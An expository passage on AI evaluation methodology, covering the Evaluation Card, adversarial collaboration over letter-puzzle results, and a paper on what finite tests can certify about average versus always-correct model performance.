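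Still, a 0.1-point difference has no scientific importance here. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data were consistent with a 15-point drop or no drop. A fixed threshold stops researchers from changing their prediction after seeing the results, but readers also need the estimate and its uncertainty. A definition can also be poor even if it is clear, public and fixed in advance. Linde and colleagues support publishing plans beforehand, but note that a plan normally covers only one combination of choices. Researchers can address this by listing in the plan every combination they intend to test.

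Jo and Wilson propose recording such decisions on their four-part Evaluation Card. The last column shows what the evaluators of models A and B might write.

| Part of the card | What the evaluator records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of capability | What a higher score means | Solves more tasks in all four attempts without breaking the rules |
| Structure of the tasks | Whether the tasks draw on different skills | All tasks count equally, with no separate skills |
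| Sources of variation | What the evaluator averages over and what stays fixed | Averages over tasks; fixes the wording, harness and settings |
| Robustness checks | Whether other theories of ability give the same conclusion | Repeats the comparison with harder tasks weighted more heavily |

The choice of theory also depends on the available data, and Jo and Wilson warn that imposing a structure on the tasks without good reason can produce misleading results.

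The card makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. If two teams' cards differ in the first part, they are measuring different things. If the cards match but the scores differ, the teams should look for errors, chance or a condition that neither recorded. But an evaluator could still write something as vague as "general reasoning ability" in the first part. Readers may also disagree about whether an entry is clear enough. The experts in Bean and colleagues' review often disagreed about whether a paper had defined what it measured.

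### Designing a test with an opponent

People who expect different results can also design the test together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. They agree on the tasks and scoring, and each side says beforehand which results would count against its view. This makes it harder for the losing side to dismiss the test as unfair.

This approach would suit the dispute about letter puzzles, in which two teams disagree about whether a shuffled alphabet exposes poor reasoning by analogy or only poor counting. Suppose a model scores 80% with the normal alphabet and 50% with a shuffled one. The teams could retest it on the shuffled alphabet with every letter's position printed in the prompt. They could agree beforehand that a score above 70% would support the counting explanation, a score below 55% would count against it, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

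A shared test works only if both sides are willing to risk being wrong, and it takes more time than publishing separate papers. The two sides may also agree on a test so narrow that neither side's main claim depends on it. Banning the disputed term before designing the test would help, because otherwise they could accept the result and still disagree about what it means.

### What a limited number of tests can establish

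People who agree on a definition may still be unable to test whether a model meets it. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, examines when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a much larger set of tasks. The answer depends on whether the claim is about average performance or about following a rule every time.

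Average performance is the easier case because an evaluator can estimate it from a random sample of users' questions without knowing how the model works.

Testing a model for several groups of users can take many more questions, but overlap between the groups reduces the number. Suppose 100 groups each ask questions evenly from a different half of the same pool. An evaluator could test each group separately, but it is more efficient to draw questions from the whole pool and reuse each answer for every group that might ask that question. On average, each question then provides information about 50 groups. Wu and colleagues show that a sufficient number of questions is proportional to

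(1 + *V*) × log(*m* / *δ*) / *ε*²

Here *m* is the number of groups, *ε* is the largest acceptable error and *δ* is the acceptable chance of exceeding it for any group. *V* measures how badly a single pool covers all the groups. It is zero if every group asks the same questions, and at most 1 in this example. Testing the groups separately replaces 1 + *V* with *m*, so sharing the pool cuts the number of questions by a factor of about 50. If no two groups asked the same question, 1 + *V* would equal *m*, and sharing would not reduce the number of questions.

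A claim that a model always follows a rule is much harder to establish. There are about 1.1 trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 that a model could be asked to add. If the model answers 3,000 randomly chosen sums correctly, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. But an error rate just under 0.1% would still mean about a billion wrong answers across all the pairs.

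Running more tests doesn't solve the problem unless the number is enormous. Suppose a model either gets every sum right or gets one block of 2,001 neighbouring sums wrong, and the evaluator doesn't know where that block might be. Even 137 million tests would have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting it. Wu and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers needs a huge number of tests to reliably distinguish perfect performance from a limited number of errors. This holds even if the model is fairly simple and the evaluator chooses each test after seeing the previous answers.

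"The model can add" could therefore mean something an afternoon of testing would support, or something no practical amount of testing could establish. The same is true of "the model is safe". Evaluators can estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers to ordinary requests, but they can't establish from its answers alone that it would never give one.

Knowing how a model works can let an evaluator find mistakes with few tests. Suppose an evaluator knows that a program checks whether the number of ones in some fixed selection of binary digits is odd or even, but doesn't know whether it uses the right selection. Any wrong selection gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the mistake about once in a million times. Few language models are this well understood, though research into their internal workings might eventually provide similar knowledge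 for particular tasks.

The impossibility result covers a broad class of simple circuits. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks, including the kind behind language models, but haven't proved them. The result also concerns what could go undetected in a model in the worst case, so it is not evidence that any real model has an undetected block of wrong answers.
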